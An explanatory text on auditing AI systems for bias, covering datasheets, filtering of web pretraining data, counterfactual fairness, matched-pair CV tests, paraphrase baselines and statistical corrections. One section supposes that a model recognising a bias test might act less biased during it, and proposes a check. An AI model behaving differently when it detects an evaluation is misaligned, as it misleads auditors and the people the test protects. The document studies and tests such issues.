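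Guessing a person's race usually means combining how common their surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Random mistakes make the groups' selection rates look closer than they are. Suppose an employer selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. If a random fifth of each group is misclassified as the other, the apparent rates become 38% and 32%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so the employer appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails. Mistakes that are not random can instead make the gap look larger than it is, for example if the method tends to misclassify Black applicants from mostly white suburbs as white and the employer favours people from those suburbs. Before relying on the guesses, the employer should test them on people who have stated their race.

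### Filters and datasheets

Somebody has usually cleaned a dataset before anyone inspects it. At the supermarket, an engineer may have deleted every CV that the software could not read, including the scanned paper forms that older applicants tend to send. If the original files survive, the team can compare each group's share of the data before and after every deletion. Otherwise, the team has to rely on any notes the engineer kept.

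A datasheet is a standard form for documenting a dataset. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have one. According to Ciston's *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, it covers the dataset's make-up, why its makers created it, how they collected it, its recommended uses and its ethical problems. The version Boyd used has seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. A datasheet should also state what is unknown. A similar document for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, lists the demographics of the original writers as unknown and impossible to recover, so later users know not to assume that the writers are typical of Somali speakers.

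Boyd tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. She asked 23 participants to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received the same 171 photographs, which she had chosen so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven participants, assigned at random, also received a datasheet. All the participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes, and Boyd then asked them a series of questions, ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

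Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Two participants with a datasheet and five without raised no problem until they were asked directly. In that sense, the datasheet group noticed problems earlier and more often, although Boyd did not compare exact times because the moment of noticing was often hard to identify. The only participant who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but did not open it.

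The evidence that the datasheet helped is encouraging but weak. If the datasheet had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. For biased training data in particular, the gap was only five people to four. The datasheet also stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, which a careless author might have left out.

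One engineer without a datasheet looked at the imbalanced set of photographs and thought them "almost uniformly distributed", which is a good reason to count the photographs in each group instead of judging by eye. The engineers who wanted to correct the imbalance disagreed about the target. Some wanted equal numbers from every group, others wanted to match the shops' customers, and one wanted to match the criminal population.

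### Text from the web

The text used in pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, comes from a vast number of mostly unidentified writers, so inspectors count features of the text itself. The simplest feature is the language it is written in. *mC4*, a multilingual collection, holds 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

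Differences within a language are harder to count. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and calculated how often the American one appeared. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the total in six pretraining collections. American forms also outnumbered British ones in all 21 datasets from later stages of training, making up 76% of 28.9 million occurrences. The method doesn't require knowing who wrote a text, but it measures only spelling and vocabulary, so it can't establish how much of the text Americans wrote, since many people outside the United States also write "color".

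In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. An automatic classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in 11 of the collections, and in an even smaller share of the other, which was restricted to educational pages. Three native speakers then read a sample from *C4*, a widely used English collection. They found features of the variety in only 23% of the texts with the highest classifier confidence, and in 45% of those with the lowest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Anyone who infers a group from text should check a sample in this way before publishing a percentage.

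Filtering can widen these gaps. The makers of *C4* deleted any page containing a word from a block list. Based on the counts Deas and colleagues give for versions with and without this step, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had labelled as African American Language. Song lyrics with swear words probably explain part of the difference. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language.

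Outsiders can rarely repeat such comparisons, because few developers now release their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in very general terms. In its report on the Gemma model, for example, Google said it used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content, but did not describe them in detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven known filters themselves and concluded that women lose the most, although the results varied by filter. The block list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A filter that keeps pages resembling a "high-quality" sample removed far more text, including 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men. A developer who applied both could therefore increase women's share of the mentions in the dataset.

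*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same block list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These are shares of already flagged sentences, not of everything written about each group. Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, though there were only two readers and the sample was weighted towards cases where the automated systems disagreed. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish, with each word list, how often it flags text about different groups. Outsiders would then have some of the information that the supermarket's team gets by comparing its files before and after a deletion.

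These counts show where a model might treat people badly, but not whether it does. In the earlier example of one cut-off for two groups, the model rejected qualified members of group B partly because the test understated their ability. If the test had measured both groups equally well, the same unbalanced dataset would have produced a model with no errors. A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model either. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore counted words and also tested trained models. They found that the models wrote mainly American English by default, and that asking for British English did not always change this.

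## Building a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test gives a model pairs of inputs that are meant to differ in only one personal attribute, and compares the outputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal version that is stricter than the tests most people run. It defines a prediction as fair to a person if its probabilities would be the same had that person belonged to a different group.

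### The formal definition

Kusner and colleagues explain the idea with a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also tend to choose red cars. Members of one race choose red cars more often too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. The causal diagram has four parts:

race (A) → red car (X) ← aggressive driving (U) → accidents (Y)

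An insurer knows each customer's race and car but can't observe how aggressively they drive. If it deletes race from its records and charges more for red cars, it will overcharge members of a race who drive red cars more often but don't drive more aggressively.

In an invented example, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, and let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. The driver's preference for red, X, equals U + A. Accidents depend only on aggressiveness, so the right premium is $100 × U. An insurer that ignores race charges $100 × X, so a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 pays $300.

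Working out what she would have paid as a member of another race takes three steps. The first is to infer her aggressiveness from the known facts, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. The second is to set A to 0. The third is to recalculate everything that depends on A, so X falls to 2 and the premium to $200. Her race has cost her $100, although the insurer never used it. If the insurer charged $100 × (X − A) instead, she would pay $200 whether A is 1 or 0. In this example the formula has to include race to be fair.

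In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P( Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a )

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The protected attribute, with a as the person's actual value | Race |
| X | The person's other recorded features | Preference for red cars |
| U | Background factors that nobody recorded and the attribute does not affect | Aggressiveness |
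| Ŷ | The model's prediction | The premium |
| A←a′ | Set the attribute to a′ and recalculate everything that depends on it | Change race, then the preference for red |

The terms after the vertical bar are the known facts about this person, and they are the same on both sides. The formula uses probabilities because those facts usually leave some doubt about U. The true outcome, Y, does not appear in the formula, so a useless model that gives everyone the same prediction would pass.

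The definition is hard to apply because someone has to supply the causal diagram and its equations, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. The insurer would have to know how much race affects the choice of car. Adjusting scores by race could also be illegal for a US employer, as using two separate cut-offs would be.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) points out that the background factors are by definition independent of the protected attribute, so a prediction that depends only on them has the same distribution in every group. An employer using such a model would select every group at the same rate, so the definition is also subject to the conflict between equal selection rates and error-free decisions.

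### From the formula to pairs of documents

Nobody has a reliable causal diagram of everything in a CV, so practical tests change only the words that reveal an attribute. The result can differ from that of the formal method. In the example of one cut-off for two groups, changing the group on the record did not help the member of group B who scored 55. But if the vocabulary in the test that was scored lowers group B's scores by ten points, the formal method would first raise that person's score to 65, and the model would then accept them.

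The matched pairs used in counterfactual tests come from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Social scientists and government agencies have used such experiments for at least fifty years to study discrimination in hiring, housing and other areas, according to Gaebler, Goel and colleagues in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. In the best-known one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names.

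Employers would notice the same CV arriving under two names, so hiring experiments that vary the name compare average responses across many employers. With a model, a tester can submit each version of a document in a fresh session and compare the two responses directly.

### One pair for the CV screener

If the supermarket's team wants to know whether its screener treats women differently, it might start with the real CV of a man called Gary Miller. The specification requires names to be hidden from the model, but the team should still enter complete CVs at the start of the process, because the software might remove a name from the top of the page and leave it in an email address.

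| Part of the CV | Original | Edited version | What else the edit may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Gary Miller | Emily Miller | Perceived age, since Gary was popular in the 1950s and Emily around 2000 |
| Quoted reference | "He never missed a shift" | "She never missed a shift" | Probably nothing |
| Hobby | Captain, men's rugby team | Captain, women's rugby team | How unusual the hobby seems |
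| Family | Father of two | Mother of two | Assumptions about who looks after the children |
| Last job | Forklift driver | Forklift driver | How typical the job seems for the applicant |

Even the unchanged line can make a different impression, because most forklift drivers are men. The team can fix the age problem by choosing names that were popular in the same years, such as Jason and Jennifer. Names that signal race can also signal class. Parents' education influences the names they choose, so changing Emily to Lakisha may also change how well-off the applicant seems. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't remove an association that most of them share.

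The team must also decide how much to edit. If it changes only the name, the CV will describe Emily Miller as a father who captains a men's team. If it changes those details too, it can't tell whether the name or the motherhood caused a difference. It could instead delete the hobby and the family details from both versions, which makes the comparison cleaner but the CVs less realistic.

### Names, pronouns and explicit labels

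Names suit hiring tests because nearly every application has one. Gaebler and colleagues drew theirs from a sample of 100,000 people on North Carolina's voter list. They trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from a name, then kept the twenty most predictive names for each of eight groups. To check that the names conveyed race and gender, they asked the language models being tested to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

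Pronouns reveal less about age or class than names do, but they indicate nothing about race. They seldom appear in CVs and are more useful in references and interview transcripts. Gaebler and colleagues left out non-binary applicants because a name alone rarely signals that identity, and too few applicants referred to themselves in the third person for pronouns to signal it.

An explicit statement, such as "I am a 60-year-old applicant", leaves no doubt about the group. It may also be the only practical way to signal some disabilities. But people rarely write this way, which can distort the result. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) reports this distortion in tests that use templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for the name of a group. Models wrongly classified these sentences as negative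 unusually often when they were about White people.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), describes how the researchers filled the gaps with six racial and ethnic labels, producing sentences such as a neutral definition of "a White cartoonist". They then had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. Some also did this with sentences about African Americans, though often to a lesser extent.

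Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are hostile to White people. American writers often mention that a president or a cartoonist is Black but leave "White" unstated, a habit linguists call markedness. The models may therefore be reacting to the oddness of a phrase like "White cartoonist", which is a plausible explanation but still a hypothesis. The effect was also smaller in one newer model, Llama-3-8B, where the widest gap between any two groups in the rate of false "negative" labels averaged two percentage points, compared with 21 for Llama-2-13B. A tester could still be misled in either direction. For example, if oddness raises the error rate for White people and hostility raises it for Black people, the two rates may look equal.

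### Real documents and invented ones

Real documents contain the kind of clutter a deployed model will have to process, but editing them takes a lot of work. Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews. They removed mentions of spouses and children and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. They then produced eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 6,408 files.

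The models had to summarise each candidate and then rate them for hiring on a scale from 1 to 5. The published study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and candidates who were not White. According to its supplement, which covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the share of applicants hired differed between groups by a few percentage points. The gaps were largest when an employer would hire only people with the top rating.

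The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They suspect the pattern comes from later stages of training intended to correct bias, but did not test this. An employer can't assume that the result applies to its own vacancies, because the models tested are several generations old and other studies of language models have found gaps in the opposite direction.

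Templates are far easier to produce in bulk. In the largest test of this kind, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points by swapping the names of politicians, countries and companies. For politicians alone, they put 984 names into about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks and ran these on 16 models in three languages with four prompt wordings, which comes to about 756 million results.

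Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the correct label, whoever it was about. For example, one described undisclosed business ties, so the correct label was "conflict of interest" for any politician. The models still gave right-wing politicians, poorer countries and defence companies less favourable labels. They also favoured female politicians over male ones: women scored 0.075 standard deviations above the average politician and men 0.019 below.

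These results show that a name can outweigh the evidence in a text, but they don't reliably show how models treat ordinary people. Swapping Donald Trump for Jacinda Ardern changes gender, party, country and public record. The women in the set may also differ from the men in ways unrelated to gender.

Elbouanani and colleagues checked their templates by measuring bias for the same names in real news articles, tweets and financial texts, after replacing the original names with a blank. For the base version of Llama-3-70B, the correlation between results from real and invented text ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. A high correlation means that both methods rank the names similarly, though the measured bias could still differ in size. The supermarket's team could run a similar check by testing 50 real CVs alongside its templates.

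### Which groups to include

A test should cover combinations of attributes as well as each attribute separately. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. A test by race alone can miss this pattern. For example, if a model raises white women's scores by one point and leaves white men's unchanged, but raises Black women's by three and lowers Black men's by two, the average change is half a point for both races.

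The category "not specified" also matters, because many forms offer it. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the accident. The study described every claimant as James (male), Mary (female), Alex (non-binary) and Taylor (gender not specified). It also ran each claim with and without the name, and with and without a written account of the accident. This gave 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations in total.

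None of the six models treated men and women significantly differently when the claim included both the name and the written account. Across all versions, nine comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests, and eight of them involved non-binary or unspecified claimants. GPT-4o accounted for seven of the nine. It awarded unspecified claimants $142 to $288 more than other groups in five comparisons where the claim included a name, and it awarded men $128 more than women when the written account was missing. Three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google, showed no significant gaps.

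The advantage for unspecified claimants was no longer significant once the researchers removed the names. This suggests that the name Taylor, or its combination with the blank gender, contributed to the advantage. Because each group had only one name, the study can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of its name. Repeating the test with twenty names for each group would help. Still, a small change in the prompt changed which group came out ahead, which is a good reason to test every version of a form that a company uses.

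### Which output to record

A yes-or-no decision is easy to interpret because it is what the applicant experiences. But a model can lower a candidate's score considerably without turning an acceptance into a rejection. Comparing scores reveals differences too small to change the decision, and comparing sums of money shows how much a difference costs. If people choose from a ranked list, a gap of a tenth of a point may decide who gets an interview.

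For the ICE-Guard study, *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice, and recorded the decisions of 11 models on a sample of them. In a third of the cases they changed a demographic detail, for example by replacing James Smith with Jamal Washington. In another third they changed the prestige of a source, and in the rest they reworded a fact to sound better or worse. The flip rate, the share of pairs of versions on which the decision changed, was 2.2% for demographic details, 5.8% for prestige and 5.0% for wording.

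Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers focus too narrowly on demographic bias. In their own test, trivial edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions. The 2.2% demographic flip rate is below that noise level, so it isn't evidence of demographic bias, but it doesn't rule out a small bias either. On 200 pairs that used details from real COMPAS records, GPT-5.2 had a demographic flip rate of 7.5%, with a margin of error from 4.6% to 12%.

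Some of the other flips may not be errors. In one example, a model recommended buying a share when a leading bank's analyst praised it but not when an amateur blogger did. An investor might reasonably give the analyst more weight. Someone has to decide that the changed detail should not matter before a flip can count as bias.

A model that gives advice may not make a decision that a test can record. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 30 careers questions from eight kinds of user, who stated their age group, gender and whether they were born in the United States or were immigrants. Neither model refused to answer anyone, but GPT-4 used significantly more cautious words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. Whether more caution is worse treatment depends on the advice, so a person needs to interpret the word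 counts.

Testers should write these choices down before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to pick the output that looks best. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard format from software testing. Each test case lists the purpose of the prompt, any conversation before it, the prompts themselves, the level of fairness required to pass, and the model's version and settings. For the supermarket, the purpose would be to decide whether a recruiter reads the CV, and the settings would include the software that hides names.

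### Whether a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a bias test might show less bias during it than in ordinary use. None of the studies described here measured this. In the closest experiment, a variation on the teaching-post study, Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The disparities remained, but the instruction did not tell the model it was being tested, and newer models may be better at detecting tests. Other researchers have found that realistic details about an employer can bring out bias that a bare prompt does not, though this could happen even if the model did not recognise the bare prompt as a test.

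Testers could fairly easily check whether a model answers differently when it knows it is being tested for bias. They could run the same pairs with and without a sentence announcing the test, then compare the gaps between paired answers. They could also ask the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test, although its answer might be unreliable. Until someone runs this experiment on the model in question, real documents and ordinary instructions are safer than obvious templates.

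### Whether anyone can switch race or sex

Some philosophers and legal scholars object to the idea of changing a person's race while keeping everything else the same. In a 2019 article on detecting racial discrimination, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that race consists largely of social relations and meanings, including where people live, what others expect of them and how others read their names. On her view, race cannot be added to a person or taken away separately, as a drug can in a medical trial. If she is right, it is unclear what it would mean for someone to have a different race and an otherwise identical life.

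Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) applied a similar argument to causal diagrams. A diagram with an arrow from sex to occupation treats them as separate things, one causing the other. But expectations about work are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, and a whole does not cause its parts. If so, nobody can change one end of the arrow and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021) add that anyone who uses such counterfactuals must first explain what the social category is and which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours to be relevant.

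Defenders of the formula have a partial reply. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, the formula can be read as comparing two hypothetical people who share the same background factors but belong to different groups, which avoids having to imagine one person changing race. This reading doesn't settle the main dispute, about which facts count as background and which are part of belonging to the group.

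A test with pairs of documents is easier to defend because the tester changes only words. The team can check whether a screener gives Emily Miller a lower score than Gary Miller without settling what sex is. But the objection still matters when the team explains the result. Suppose a model marks down Lakisha but not Black applicants whose names suggest wealthier parents. A tester who treats class as separate from race will say that the name Lakisha gave a misleading measure of racial bias. Kohler-Hausmann's view suggests that the association between Black names and poverty is part of how racial discrimination works, so testing only middle-class names would hide some of it. The team could test both kinds of name and report the results separately.

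### Unequal outcomes without a single flip

A model can pass a name-swapping test and still reject qualified women far more often than qualified men. Suppose an early version of the supermarket's screener receives job dates and rejects everyone with a career break. Among qualified applicants, 100 of 400 women and 30 of 600 men have had one, so the false rejection rate is 25% for women and 5% for men. But changing an applicant's name from Gary to Emily never changes the decision, because the job dates stay the same.

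Applications can still reveal race and gender after the obvious signals are removed. In the teaching-post study, Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the real applications, and GPT-3.5's impact ratios changed relatively little. A simple statistical model could also predict applicants' race and gender about as well from the edited files as from the originals, possibly because of past jobs and ways of speaking. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 used the remaining information unfairly, since the groups may have differed in their qualifications. But if it did, swapping names could not have revealed it.

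The supermarket's team can test the effect of career breaks directly, because its specification lists them as a difference to check. But to remove a two-year break from a CV, the team must either add two years of work, which makes the applicant more experienced, or start the career two years later, which makes the applicant look younger. Testing both versions would show whether the choice affects the result. The team also needs the false rejection rates of real applicants, because it can write pairs of CVs only for features it already suspects of causing bias.

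## Reading the results of a counterfactual test

Suppose the supermarket's team changes the names on 200 men's CVs to women's names, and the screener's decision changes for 18 of them. The team can't yet report this as bias, because every edit changes a document's wording as well as the attribute, and wording alone can affect a language model's output. If replacing "managed a team" with "led a team" changes 16 decisions, the 18 changes may have little to do with sex.

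Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in medicine in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender is medically relevant. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the gender words, and to 14.1% when they only reworded a sentence. That is about 137 answers against 130, a gap that chance could easily produce. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often, but the gap was wider, at 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for rewording. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, so the larger model probably does react slightly to gender.

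### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues suggest using a paraphrase much as drug trials use a placebo, which some patients receive because taking any pill can make people feel better. A paraphrase changes the text without changing the attribute, so it indicates how much the output varies when only the wording is different.

1. Make the targeted edit, such as swapping the patient's gender, and calculate what share of the tokens it changes.
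2. Have another language model reword the original so that the meaning stays the same and a similar share of tokens changes.
3. Run the original, the edited version and the paraphrase through the model under test, and measure how far the output for each altered version is from the output for the original.
4. Compare the two changes case by case, and test whether the edit's effect is larger than the paraphrase's by more than chance would explain.

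One test text is a 58-token question from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and the matching paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" intense with "fairly" intense in the description of the ache. The paraphrasing model had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target share of changed tokens.

Matching the size of the edit matters because bigger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whether patients could manage their problem at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A tester who compared a one-word edit with a complete rewrite could therefore miss real bias.

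### Three ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the number of changed decisions divided by the number of cases. In the supermarket's test, the change of name flipped 18 of 200 decisions (9%) and the paraphrase flipped 16 (8%), so the excess is one percentage point. To judge whether chance could explain it, the team can use a bootstrap. A computer draws 200 CVs at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess, thousands of times over. The p-value is the share of draws with no excess, and a small one suggests that the excess is not just luck. On the medical questions, the p-value was 0.27 for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger one.

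A flip rate misses any change that leaves the decision the same. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. If P holds the probabilities for the original, Q those for the altered version and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) ÷ M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) ÷ M(k)]

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Say the screener gives Gary Miller a 95% chance of being shortlisted and Emily Miller 85%. The averages are 90% for yes and 10% for no. The first sum is 0.95 log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.024. The second is about 0.018, so the divergence is 0.021, although both applicants are shortlisted and the flip rate is zero. If a paraphrase of Gary's CV gives 0.005, the excess is 0.016. The team would calculate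 this for every CV and use a paired t-test, which compares the average excess with how much it varies between CVs.

Divergence doesn't show whom a change favours. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression coefficient, based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The equation is

Δ = β × d + ε

Here Δ is the log-odds for the edited document minus the log-odds for its paraphrase. The variable d is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male, β is the average effect of a swap to female, and ε is whatever the swap doesn't explain. Because d is always +1 or −1, you can estimate β by multiplying each Δ by its d and averaging the results. The table shows this calculation for two invented models.

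| CV | Swap | d | Δ, model 1 | Δ, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary | to female | +1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Jason | to female | +1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily | to male | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Jennifer | to male | −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Estimate of β | | | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The changes average 0.5 in size for both models, but only model 1 consistently marks down the female version.

Divergence and log-odds require the model's output probabilities, which the developers of closed models may not provide. Outsiders can't get them for Anthropic's Claude models, for example. Without them, a tester can submit the same document many times and count the answers. With ten runs, an estimate of a probability near 50% can easily be off by 30 percentage points, and it takes about 400 runs to bring the margin down to five. Averaging over many documents cancels some of the error. An auditor can avoid more of this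 repetition and error if the company allows more access.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If a model has no bias, a test at the usual 5% level still has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A team that compares many groups, job types and measures will almost certainly find apparent bias unless it corrects for the number of comparisons.

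The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with four tests a p-value has to be below 0.0125. Holm's method puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 4, the next with 5% ÷ 3 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg method has the looser aim of limiting the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank × 5% ÷ 4, and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. With p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, Bonferroni accepts one finding, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg three. Whichever method the team uses, it has to count every comparison it made, including any it left out of the report.

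### Earlier findings against the baseline

Yang and colleagues applied their procedure to three published datasets. The first was MedPerturb, which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) built to compare how language models and clinicians respond when a patient's description changes in gender or style. *The MedPerturb Dataset* had reported that such changes influenced the models more than the clinicians.

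The re-analysis used 100 descriptions and two Llama models. Yang and colleagues swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hesitant phrases, or added colourful language such as exclamations. They asked the models whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models make 120 tests, of which only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

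If no edit had mattered, about six of the 120 tests would have been significant without the correction, and fewer than one with it. The effect of colourful language is therefore probably real, although some of its paraphrases changed much less text than the edits did, which makes an effect easier to find. The result for gender is harder to interpret because a hundred cases is a small sample, and the smaller model's answer to the resources question was yes for 99 of them, so an edit had little chance of flipping it.

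The second dataset, DiscrimEval, comes from Anthropic. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), the company's researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions about loans, visas, parole and similar matters. They reviewed 96 of these, kept 70, and varied the age, race and gender of the person concerned. Because they worked at Anthropic, they could read the probabilities Claude 2.0 assigned to each answer. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Their discrimination score is the difference between a person's log-odds of a yes and those of a 60-year-old white man, so if he had a 50% chance of a yes, someone with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance.

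Yang and colleagues ran the same decisions on the two Llama models, comparing the 60-year-old white man with 14 other descriptions. The raw differences were large; on the bigger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.00. But none of the 14 comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline on either model. This doesn't contradict the Claude 2.0 result, which came from a different model.

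It is also weaker evidence against discrimination than it seems, because none of the five measures used here records the direction of a change. Suppose one edit raises nearly everyone's log-odds by one, while paraphrases raise some people's by one and lower others' by one. The changes are the same size, but only the edit favours a group. Tamkin and colleagues had also used a language model to rewrite the questions in other formats, including bulleted lists and emotional appeals, and found that the pattern in Claude 2.0 persisted. Random sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

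For the third dataset, Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance could explain. But in the larger model, the swap changed the answer for only 0.7 percentage points more of the biographies than the paraphrase did, or about 31, because a shift of 0.5 is most likely to change the answer when the model is undecided.

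| Chance of "professor" before the swap | Chance after a shift of −0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 98.4% |
| 99.99997% | 99.99995% |

The models were usually very confident, often with log-odds of 15 or more in either direction, as in the last row. A CV screener may have many more borderline cases. If 1,000 women each had a 50% chance of being shortlisted, a shift of −0.5 in log-odds would mean about 120 fewer were shortlisted.

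### Arguments over the baseline

The best argument for the baseline is that testers without one have reported noise as bias. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study in which GPT-2, a model from 2019, decided whether to give patients pain relief. Five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender showed a significant difference, but in four of those five, a paraphrase that changed the text by the same amount also had a significant effect.

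Comparing an edit's effect with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt is a weaker check than comparing it with the effect of paraphrasing. On MedPerturb, edits changed the answers more than repeated runs did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond paraphrasing. The two checks use different statistics, so the difference in baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

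A baseline could be so strict that nothing passes. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and every measure detected the change.

A paraphrase baseline can set too high a threshold for an attribute's effect, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. A "fairly" intense ache is arguably worse than a "somewhat" intense one, and a doctor might treat it differently. If so, part of the baseline is a proper response to new information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their null results mean only that an effect is indistinguishable from the baseline. Small samples also hide real effects. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, flip rates missed moderate effects that divergence detected.

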